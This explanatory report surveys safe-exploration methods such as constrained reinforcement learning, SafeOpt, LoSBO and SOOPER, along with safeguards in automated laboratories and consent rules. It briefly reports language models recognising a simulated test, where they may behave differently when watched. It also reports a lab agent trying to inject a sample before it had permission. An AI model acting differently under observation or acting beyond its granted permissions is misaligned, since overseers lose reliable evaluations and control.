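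Some useful actions, such as driving, carry a small chance of death even when everyone is careful, so banning all of them would end road testing. The operator can instead set a maximum chance of irreversible harm for the whole programme, divide it by the number of planned trials, and forbid any trial whose risk exceeds that share or cannot be estimated. The system then needs a limit on something it can measure, such as speed or distance from a pedestrian, because it cannot measure the chance of a death directly.

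## Keeping trials within known safe limits

Even after an operator has ruled out trials that could do irreversible harm, the remaining trials need limits that hold while the system is still learning. A reactor may have to stay below a certain pressure, or a robot may have to keep a certain distance from people. Such a limit is a safety constraint if it is measurable and every trial must respect it, whatever the system could learn by crossing it. However, the system cannot reliably predict which trials would cross it. Several methods address this problem, but their guarantees cover quite different things.

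### Limits on average cost

The standard mathematical version is the constrained Markov decision process. The system follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Every action earns some reward and may also incur a cost, such as one point for each moment a robot spends too close to an obstacle. If d is the limit on cost, the problem is:

Maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

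A common way to solve this is to subtract a penalty, λ × (average cost − d), from the reward. The software raises λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many such methods respect the limit only once learning has finished. That may be fine in a simulator, but a live trial can hurt people while the software is still learning.

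The limit also applies only to the average. Suppose a disaster costs 1,000 points and happens once in 10,000 runs. It adds very little to the expected cost:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

If the limit on average cost per run is 25 and a disaster is assigned a cost of 1,000, a policy with no other costs could cause a disaster in one run in 40 and still comply. The operator could assign the disaster a higher cost, but the system estimates the average from its own runs. If a disaster occurs in one run in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of including none, and the higher cost would then have no effect on the estimate.

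One response is to limit the cost of the worst runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, known as conditional value at risk. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot steers past hazards to a goal, with a cost limit of 25 per run. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. However, the average cost of all runs also exceeded the limit in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. The exception averaged 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth, but it barely did the task, earning a reward of 2.9 when the best algorithms earned over 25.

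Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks. The reward collapsed towards zero before the worst runs came close to the limit. In two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept a good reward. The difference seems to be whether the system can reliably produce runs that are both safe and useful. In the navigation tasks, the hazards may have been in the way. If a system cannot do its job safely, a stricter constraint may only reveal this, which is still useful to an approver.

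Even this measure can miss a rare disaster. The one-in-10,000 disaster adds only one point to the average of the worst tenth, and there is a 99% chance that it would not occur in the 100 test runs that Tetteh and Fleming used for each policy. To show with 95% confidence that such a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without one. When the possible harm is serious, the system therefore needs some reason to believe that a trial is safe before running it.

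### Expanding from a safe starting point

SafeOpt is an algorithm that requires such a reason for every trial. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built it on Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning something when each trial is expensive. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the result at each untried setting with a margin for error, and uses both to choose the next trial. SafeOpt adds a rule that a chosen measure must never fall below a threshold. It works as follows:

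1. The operator supplies at least one setting already known to be safe.
2. After each trial, the model calculates a lower bound on the safety measure at each setting. The true value should be above this bound with high probability.
3. The software assumes that the measure changes by at most L for each unit of distance between settings. It certifies a new setting only if the lower bound at a setting it has already certified, minus L times the distance, is still at or above the threshold.
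4. Among the certified settings, it looks for those that might be the best and those whose results might allow it to certify more. It tries whichever of these is the most uncertain.
5. It repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Suppose a reactor is running at 60 °C, and the lower bound on its safety margin is 10 units. The operator believes that the margin shrinks by at most 2 units per degree. Then:

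Lowest possible margin at 65 °C = 10 − 2 × 5 = 0

The system may therefore try 65 °C but not 66 °C. If a trial at 65 °C shows a margin of at least 6, the system can next try temperatures up to 68 °C.

But if the margin can shrink by 4 units per degree, the margin at 65 °C could be 10 − 4 × 5 = −10, and the reactor would cross its limit in a trial that the software had certified. A smaller step, to 62 °C, could have revealed the mistake while the reactor was still within its limit. The operator would expect a margin of at least 6 there but could find one as low as 2. An operator who is unsure of the slope should therefore also cap the size of each step.

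The method cannot cross a dangerous region. If temperatures from 75 °C to 85 °C are unsafe and the best setting is 90 °C, which is safe, SafeOpt will never find it. Sui and colleagues therefore aim for the best setting that the system can reach through safe steps. They prove that, with a probability the operator chooses in advance, every trial is safe and the system eventually gets close to that setting.

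This probability covers the whole run, but not every such guarantee does. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that all trials stay within their limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of rounds and δ is a small allowance for failure in each. If δ is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is 99% after 10 rounds and zero after 1,000. An approver told that a system is "99% safe" should ask whether the figure applies to one trial or all of them.

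Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on two existing datasets. One contained film ratings, and a trial was unsafe if it recommended a film the user had rated below the overall average. The other came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, and a bad setting is often painful for the rats. SafeOpt rarely chose anything unsafe in either test, while a standard algorithm soon did. For one film user, the standard algorithm's fourth recommendation was already unsafe.

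### When the assumptions are wrong

The lower bound in SafeOpt is the model's prediction minus β times its uncertainty. Theory provides a formula for β, but the usual versions are often so cautious that the system cannot explore at all. Engineers therefore tend to choose a round number such as 2 or 3. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this shortcut by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial problem:

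| How they set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| By a modern formula, with the problem's true complexity | 0 |
| By the same formula, with the complexity set too low | 1,338 |

The operator had asked for a failure rate of at most 1% in the last two cases, so the third failed at about 13 times the limit. The zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had built the problem themselves and knew its complexity, a technical measure of how sharply the results can vary. They know of no way to calculate it from what an engineer would normally know about a real machine.

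Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler rule, LoSBO, which does not need this number. It certifies a setting if the reading at a nearby setting, minus the largest possible measurement error and the largest possible change between the two settings, is at or above the threshold. If the reactor's instrument shows a margin of 12 at 60 °C and can be wrong by at most 2, the true margin is at least 10, and 65 °C is allowed as before. If the limits on error and slope are correct, no trial is unsafe. The statistical model still chooses among the certified settings, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

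Someone still has to supply the maximum slope, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it from live trials, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Despite this criticism, most applications still use a fixed β, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). These applications include drones and walking robots, and one project reported safety violations because its model had the wrong settings. The review says that this shortcut often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That is a fair defence when the worst outcome is a broken propeller, but not when a falling drone could injure someone.

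### Falling back on a conservative policy

SafeOpt suits problems with a few settings and separate trials. A system driving a car makes many decisions every second, and each affects what it can safely do next. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the system a conservative policy to fall back on. The policy may perform poorly, but it must be safe. It can come from a simulator or recorded data.

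Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps track of the cost during each run. Before each exploratory action, it checks whether:

Cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < budget

The estimate covers the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the conservative policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has already cost 4. The system may take the action if the estimate is 5, but if it is 7, the conservative policy takes over. (The actual calculation gives slightly less weight to later costs.) The estimate is pessimistic because the software adds an extra cost wherever its model of the world is uncertain. As the software collects data, this extra cost shrinks and the software can allow more actions.

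SOOPER trains its exploratory policy in simulation, using a model it has learned. A simulated run ends as soon as the conservative policy would have taken over, and the system gets credit only for a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned from then on. This encourages the system to find better actions that do not trigger the conservative policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. They also show that total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks. Both results assume that the conservative policy is safe in every version of the world that the system treats as plausible, and that the real world is one of them.

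SOOPER's limit covers the early runs as well as the final policy, but it applies only to the expected (average) value, so the one-in-10,000 disaster could still fall within it. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular situations as future work.

In five simulated tasks, the researchers changed the physics after training the conservative policy. SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout learning in all five, and it performed at least as well as any competing method that also did so. It also stayed within its limits when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1.

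They then tested it on a real remote-controlled racing car, which received 60 commands a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. By the end of training, it earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget. In a second version, the conservative policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving. The researchers repeated each experiment five times. The results are encouraging, but a fault that affects one run in five would still be absent from all five runs about a third of the time. The car could also have touched a tyre and still stayed within the budget.

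The methods differ both in what they promise and in what the operator must already know:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on average cost | At best, average cost once learning has finished | A cost for each harm |
| SafeOpt | Every trial in a run, with a chosen probability | A safe start, the maximum slope and a limit on complexity |
| LoSBO | Every trial, with certainty | A safe start, the maximum slope and the maximum measurement error |
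| SOOPER | Expected cost in every run, with a chosen probability | A safe conservative policy and limits on how wrong the model can be |

### Trying it in simulation first

Simulation keeps the system's early failures from harming people, but *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that perfect simulators are rarely available for robotics or autonomous driving. The operator therefore needs to know how much the simulator differs from the real world.

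The most direct test is to put the simulator and the real machine in the same state, give them the same command and compare the results. Wendl and colleagues' theory allows for a simulator if this difference has a known limit for every state and command. A finite number of comparisons cannot establish that limit without further assumptions, and the most important situations may be too dangerous to try on the real machine.

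Another approach is to train the system on many versions of the simulator. For a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole, Wendl and colleagues varied the length of the pole and the strength of the motor. During training, they added a penalty wherever the versions disagreed about what would happen next, which made the policy more cautious in those situations.

This protects against errors within the range the designers chose, but it may not help when the simulator leaves something out. In the simulated racing task, the researchers trained the conservative policy on a model that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground, then tested it on a model that included this interaction. They could not have varied the grip in training, because the first model did not include it. SOOPER handled the change, but a less cautious starting policy might not have been safe.

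Vignola and colleagues show how quickly a poor simulator can make a safety guarantee impractical. Their algorithm draws many possible versions of the world and requires the policy to respect the safety limit in all of them. To be safe with high probability, it needs enough versions for at least one to be close to the truth. For a machine described by four numbers, and a 1% chance that no version is close enough, their formula requires at least 14,000 versions if the simulator's error is at most 2 on the technical scale they use, and at least 300 million if it is at most 3. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, but a system that uses fewer loses the formal guarantee.

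More simulation does not necessarily close the gap between simulation and reality. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that learned in simulation and then controlled a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. The paper gives a limit on how far the policies can violate their constraints during training. This limit includes a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows, and a bias in the estimates, which may remain. The real robots' success is experimental evidence that the policies transferred, but the limit on training violations does not by itself guarantee transfer.

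Language models may also recognise that they are in a simulation, as two did when Anthropic recreated its badly configured hacking test in 2026. A model may behave differently when it thinks the consequences are real, so its failure rate in simulation could be higher or lower than its rate in real use.

An agent can also learn bad habits in a simulator that doesn't penalize damage. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to explore simulated worlds, including a household and a crafting game. They rewarded exploration by the share of important places, objects and possible actions the agents discovered, with no penalty for harm. This is reasonable in a game, but an agent trained this way should not explore a company's live systems until somebody has added limits and tested them.

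### Harms that nobody measured

All these methods protect only against harms that someone has thought to measure. For Wendl and colleagues' racing car, the measure of harm covered only hitting any of the three tyres, with faster collisions counted as worse, and leaving the rectangular arena. If a child had walked into the arena and the car had hit her, the recorded harm could have been zero. The software's caution under uncertainty might not have helped, because it applied to uncertainty about how the car would move, not about who might be in front of it.

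A system can learn what is harmful, but only from examples in which the harm is recorded. It can learn that fast collisions are worse than slow ones, but not that noise disturbs the neighbours if nobody records their complaints. SOOPER can estimate an unknown cost function from data and add a margin for uncertainty, though *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that estimating constraints may restrict exploration further.

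A better way to protect unexpected victims is to limit something that makes many kinds of harm worse. Halving a car's speed reduces its kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever it hits. Limits on force, voltage and the number of messages sent work similarly. They do not cover every kind of harm, since a slow car can still block a fire exit and a single message can reveal someone's diagnosis.

Designers can also penalise any change the system makes to its surroundings, without first deciding which changes are bad. This would discourage it from blocking the exit, provided its sensors register the exit. But useful work also changes things, so someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that some violations may not fit into a smooth numerical penalty.

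Staying close to established practice may protect people better. If a factory has run a process for ten years without complaints, that is some evidence against harm, including kinds of harm that nobody measured. A conservative policy copied from that process keeps some of this protection, whereas one that comes from a simulator has been tested only against what the simulator includes. In SOOPER, however, even a copied policy has a weakness, because the system returns to it only when the measured cost is at risk of exceeding the budget. The operator would also have to limit how far exploratory actions may depart from the old process, which would probably slow learning.

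An approver can check for gaps by going through the list of people the trial could reach and asking, for each person, which part of the cost function would rise if they were hurt. No part would rise if a child near the racing car were hurt. The operator could add a sensor and a penalty for approaching a person, but a fence around the arena would be simpler and would not depend on what the system had learned.

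## Screening and authorising experiments in automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory can stay within every temperature and pressure limit and still run an experiment that nobody should have ordered, or misinterpret the result of a sensible one. Whoever approves such a laboratory therefore has to check which experiments it accepts, how it runs them and what it concludes from them.

### From a request to a result

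In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent limited control of an instrument that separates a chemical sample and identifies what is in it. The goal was to find which oxidant produced the most of a certain dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants at four strengths, and chemists reviewed the plan. People prepared the 28 small samples, including four controls, on a single plate.

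Before a series of measurements begins, the agent drafts its limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the samples it may use. A researcher reviews and approves these limits once, and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. The agent can then choose, submit and interpret measurements without further approval.

It cannot send commands straight to the instrument, however. Each request goes through software checks in this order:

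1. On the laboratory's server, software checks that the request is complete, that it fits the approved limits and method, and that nobody has triggered the emergency stop.
2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and that the agent is acting for someone with access to the project.
3. On the instrument's own computer, another program checks that the method is on an approved list, that the queue has room and that nobody else is using the instrument.

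The agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all within the first 52 minutes. Six were repeats of an earlier call or requests for a sample already in the queue. Two would have set up the same campaign again, two clashed with another session, and one came when the queue was full. In the remaining case, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had given it permission to act. None of the checks covers chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate agent to assess these hazards before anyone approves the limits.

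The agent never exceeded its injection limit, but about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the record without a second approval. The limit also didn't count 12 injections, 11 of which the agent had submitted before the campaign was approved. In this experiment an extra injection wasted little more than time, but the same gaps would matter a great deal if the limit were on a toxic reagent. An approver should ask who can change each limit and whether it counts everything the system does.

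A limit can also affect how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues later replayed the saved measurements with different limits on the number of injections. When the agent could measure only some of the 28 samples, it typically reached the best one around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had enough injections for all 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a tight limit may make a system choose its trials more carefully.

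AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in Nature in November 2026, does more of the work itself. A user types a request in ordinary language, and several AI agents turn it into a molecular biology experiment. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. In that version, one agent plans the procedure with help from another that searches the literature, and a third rules out plans that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have. A fourth writes the code for the instruments, and a fifth runs it and checks the results. If the results are disappointing, a sixth suggests why, and the planner tries again.

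AutoDNA first runs the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes, equipment positions and instrument settings. A Chinese news report, 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), says the simulation once caught code that would have taken a fluorescence reading before the sample was in the instrument.

Google's VERID system requires every block of commands to be simulated before it runs. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the system rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. In another test, the simulation did not predict that dye would settle at the bottom of the wells. Each step should have passed on 50% of the dye but passed on about 69%. After five such steps, a solution would be about five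 times too strong. The agent noticed that the readings were wrong and suspected poor mixing, but a person found the physical causes by watching the video. Little was lost because these trials used dye and water. The same error in a drug experiment could make a harmless dose look toxic or a toxic dose look harmless.

| Stage | What checks it | Example of a problem caught | What can still get through |
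|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chemists, or software that knows the reagent stock | A plan that needs missing reagents | A dangerous purpose |
| Limits | The researcher who approves them | An injection before the agent had permission | A later change that skips approval |
| Instrument code | A simulation | A reading with no sample in place | Physical effects missing from the simulation |
| Submission | The laboratory's software | A clash over the instrument | A hazardous request that fits every rule |
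| Execution | Sensors and cameras | Dye stuck at the bottom of a well | Harm that no sensor registers |
| Result | The agent, then scientists | A failed sample transfer | A compound mistaken for another |

### How much each system decided alone

Berkeley's A-Lab makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The system used computed data, the literature and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the laboratory's AI agent now interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction of the research and decide what to test. If a rack jams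 at night, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, then tries to fix the problem from bed.

In its longest reported run, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back. According to 网易科技, this took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, during which people mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people working on the project also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

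| System | What people decided | What the software decided | What people did during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | The overall task of making the target compounds | How to make them, and whether it had succeeded | Re-analysed the results after publication |
| AutoDNA, 2026 | The goal of each request | Procedure, code, timing and revisions | Refilled supplies, fixed faults, interpreted some results |
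| Liu and colleagues' agent, 2026 | The limits, and that it should measure every sample | The order, the repeats and a first interpretation | Sent instructions and raised the limit |

Approvers should consider the range of actions a system can take before they consider how long it runs without instructions, which is a poor measure of the risk. Liu and colleagues' agent once went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results, but it could not mix anything new because people had already prepared every sample. AutoDNA can choose reagents and concentrations, so it has far more ways to go wrong, even in a short run.

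### Run-time checks on the equipment

*Safe-SDL* (2026), by researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and several other Chinese institutions, proposes safeguards for laboratories where a language model writes the plans. It mainly addresses commands that are valid as code but dangerous to carry out.

The first safeguard is a defined operating range, which lists the conditions under which the laboratory may run by itself. These include temperatures, pressures, which chemicals may meet, where a robot arm may move and which steps must come before others. Designers then write each condition as a rule that a machine can check. If x stands for the current state of the laboratory, every rule has the form:

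c(x) ≤ 0

For a reactor with a limit of 80 °C, c(x) is the temperature minus 80. A rule of this kind detects a violation, but a reactor at 79.9 °C and heating quickly still satisfies it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a run-time check called a control barrier function, which slows the approach to a limit. Write h for the remaining margin:

h = 80 − temperature

Suppose the reactor is at 70 °C and each step may use at most 20% of the remaining margin. The margin is 10 °C, so the next step may use 2 °C and the next reading may not exceed 72 °C. The margin is then 8 °C, so the following step may use only 1.6 °C. In general:

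Next margin ≥ 0.8 × present margin

Even if the system uses its full allowance at every step, it will be at about 78.9 °C after ten steps and will never reach 80 °C. If the agent requests 76 °C on the first step, the controller picks the closest permitted command, which allows 72 °C, rather than rejecting the whole experiment. This check works within a single trial, whereas safe Bayesian optimisation chooses the settings for the next one.

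The guarantee holds only if some available action can always satisfy the rule. Suppose a reaction gives off enough heat to raise the temperature by 3 °C in the next step, even with the heater off. The cooling system must then remove at least 1 °C to keep the reading from exceeding 72 °C. If it can remove only half a degree, no command will satisfy the rule. The guarantee depends equally on an accurate thermometer. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the reactor will pass 80 °C while the software still records 77 °C.

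*Safe-SDL* deals with some of these dangers before the experiment begins. The software logs the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole change, checks the simulated path against the rules, and only then carries it out and confirms the result. In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan and requests a slower one. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passes.

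*Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause physical harm because each safety layer would catch the mistakes of the one above, but this is too strong if the layers share the same information. If the simulator underestimates the heat of a reaction, the plan will also pass the test that relies on the simulation. Sensors may detect the problem once the reaction starts, but some processes are too fast for a person to respond. One method of making materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such equipment, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the total energy available and fitting pressure-relief devices that work even if every computer fails.

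The same paper suggests letting a laboratory run with less supervision after "hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. That threshold is reasonable for minor faults, but such a record is weak evidence about serious ones, since 300 operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below about 1%.

### What the safety tests measure

One reason for these outside checks is that language models can be poor judges of laboratory hazards. *Safe-SDL*, citing LabSafety Bench, reports that models often failed to identify dangerous situations in complex scenarios. The benchmark tests whether models can spot hazards, evaluate procedures and choose a response to an emergency. Those results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Even so, a model that recognises a hazard when asked about it may overlook the same hazard while planning an experiment.

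LABSHIELD comes closer to testing a robot's work. According to *Labference* (2026), it uses questions about several views of a laboratory to test whether a model recognises hazards and plans safely. No robot carries out the plan, so the test cannot show whether a robot would make physical errors such as dropping a flask.

*Labference* tests the connection between choosing an action and completing it. In its first trials, a robot had to read a balance's display, work out what weight was still missing, and place the right weights on it. A system driven by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped things. Some other systems successfully moved a weight, but it was the wrong one. With so few trials, the GPT system's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Choosing the right action and carrying it out are separate abilities,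 and an approver needs evidence of both.

### A safe procedure with a dangerous purpose

The checks on equipment do not assess the purpose of an experiment. James Zou of Stanford University made this point in a comment that Nature published alongside the AutoDNA paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means the experiment runs as planned without damaging equipment or hurting anyone nearby. Biosecurity means preventing people from obtaining or using biological materials to do harm. AutoDNA's simulation can detect an instrument being used in the wrong order, but it would pass a harmful experiment whose code had no errors.

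The difference matters more as laboratories become easier to use. AutoDNA is meant for non-specialists. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, has opened a service that lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, get a price and have robots run it. In a traditional laboratory, a colleague might ask what an odd request was for, but a remote service has to build that question into its procedures. Turner cautions that the AutoDNA paper does not show that novices could do dangerous biological work with such a system, or how much it would help them. The paper's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals.

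Zou calls for screening proposed experiments before they run. Broadly, software compares a request with lists of controlled or dangerous materials, and a specialist reviews any match or unclear case. *Safe-SDL* describes a chemistry system, ChemCrow, that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals before it starts planning. A list can identify dangerous materials, but a reviewer also needs to know who is asking, where they work and how they intend to use the result.

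False alarms make screening harder. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the screen flags 95% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will flag about 200 harmless ones and probably the dangerous one. A reviewer who has cleared the first 150 may no longer be reading carefully. The laboratory can reduce the reviewer's load by recording which types of work each team is permitted to do, so that the reviewer sees only requests outside those permissions.

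Screening depends on access control, the rules on who may order which experiments and handle which materials. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that tracking dangerous materials and restricting access mainly prevent deliberate misuse but also make accidents less likely, because only trained people handle the materials. It also identifies a risk from small laboratories and hobbyists who mean no harm but lack the training or equipment to work safely. Screening only for bad intentions would miss them.

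Records let an investigator find out who asked for an experiment, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. The records should not depend on the agent's own account. In Riddle's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, recalls the "really wild moment" when she first saw a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. Such an entry is convenient but can contain the same mistake as the experiment it describes. VERID also saves instrument data, the state of the equipment before and after each block of commands, and video, which is how the person in the dye test found the fault.

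Different manufacturers' instruments often need different commands, so a safeguard built for one laboratory may not work in another. Zou argues for standard connections between AI agents and instruments, because without them every automated laboratory could become a custom engineering project. A standard would let laboratories share well-tested checks, but any flaw in those checks would affect everyone who used them. A standard would also make it easier to connect an agent to equipment whose owner had not thought about screening.

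### Who bears the cost of a failure

Laboratory staff are usually the first people at risk. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents that automated laboratories have reported, but not how often each occurred. They include reactions that overheated, robots that collided with equipment, incompatible chemicals combined by mistake, and departures from biological procedures that weakened containment. People in neighbouring rooms and buildings share some of these risks, especially from a fire or an escape of dangerous material, but unlike the staff, they may not know that an automated experiment is running.

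A wrong result can harm people much further away, because other scientists may build on it. In the best-known case, outside researchers questioned whether the materials in the A-Lab's 2023 paper were really new and whether the data supported the claims. Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* addresses both points. The A-Lab had identified its products by X-ray diffraction, a method of inferring a material's structure from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. Different structures can be hard to tell apart this way.

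*Author Correction*, Briefly's summary of the correction, reports that people re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. The correction also explained that "new" meant new to the system's prediction software, not necessarily to science. The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel".

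Confirming 36 out of 40 is a good result for a young technology, and the four inconclusive cases may not all be wrong. The complaint is that the A-Lab got the publicity in November 2023, while outside scientists spent their own time finding the problems. If a specialist needed one day to check each compound, checking the 41 that the laboratory reported after 17 days of work would take 41 days. Scientific American reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so the burden on human checkers could grow quickly.

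An error can also spread inside the laboratory before anyone outside sees it. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. Because the instrument measured mass, it could not tell the two apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complicated mixture. The remedy was to add a second method that measures a different property. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of similar silent failures in biology, including contamination, mixed-up samples and drifting conditions.

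The dye experiment shows what good checking can look like. Three chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and the team made a pure sample of it to compare. They also analysed the same measurements with the instrument maker's software, which gave closely matching results for the stronger oxidants. The researchers reported that three of the weaker ones were too close to rank. The laboratory that ran the experiment did all this skilled work before publishing. An approver could require operators to budget for similar independent checks along with the robots and reagents.

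### Must a person approve every experiment?

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes, thinks AutoDNA has too little human oversight because users can't keep track of an operation once they have set it up. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he says. A person may notice that a request is strange even though it breaks no rule, and can ask the requester about it. Someone whose name is on the approval also has a reason to consider the people near the laboratory. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, partly agrees with Lucks. He says the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

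The main argument against requiring people to approve everything is that there is too much to approve. AutoDNA's long run involved a hardware operation about every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, too many for anyone to review each one properly. Approving whole experiments is easier, but there can still be too many. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that an OpenAI model and Ginkgo's robots achieved a 40% cut in the cost of making proteins without living cells. The project involved more than 36,000 different reactions, according to Scientific American. Approving them at one minute each would take more than 600 hours, and a minute is not long enough to understand an unfamiliar reaction.

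The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often mean different things by "experiment". A person can judge a campaign's purpose, materials and worst plausible outcome, while software is better at checking thousands of pipette movements. Liu and colleagues divide the work this way, with a person approving the campaign once and software checking each measurement. This arrangement suits experiments that vary a few familiar settings. It is harder to defend when the agent may choose new chemicals or organisms, because the person who approved the campaign cannot have considered them all.

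A reasonable rule would require a person to approve every campaign, and to give new approval before the system uses a material, method or level of hazard that the original approval did not cover. Approving each experiment is worth the delay when biological material could spread outside the laboratory or a reaction could injure someone if it went wrong. Raising a limit should also need approval, preferably from someone other than the researcher who wants the extra results.

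## Obtaining consent and permission when people are affected

A laboratory can risk its own reagents, but owning the equipment does not entitle it to accept risks on other people's behalf. When a trial affects people, the operator may need their consent, permission from whoever has authority over the place or system, or both. Medical research has the most developed rules on this.

### What the research rules cover

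In the United States, the main regulation on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, which about twenty federal departments and agencies share. Researchers must normally get people's informed consent, after telling them the study's purpose, procedures, duration and foreseeable risks, and that they may refuse or leave without penalty. An institutional review board, a committee that includes at least one person from outside the institution, must also approve most studies beforehand. It checks that researchers have minimised risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

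Consent alone is not always enough. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, observe that research regulations around the world set no limit on the risks consenting adults may accept, but that most review committees still consider some risks too high.

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies by intervening or interacting with them, or by using their identifiable private information. Someone who sees a randomly chosen headline could fit that definition. But the rule applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company's self-funded test of which of two checkout pages sells more meets neither condition. The same experiment might therefore need a review board's approval at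 a university but not at a company, although the risk to the subjects is identical. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds them.

### Facebook's news feeds

The best-known company experiment took place in January 2012, when Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. For some users, the software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a comparable number of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction.

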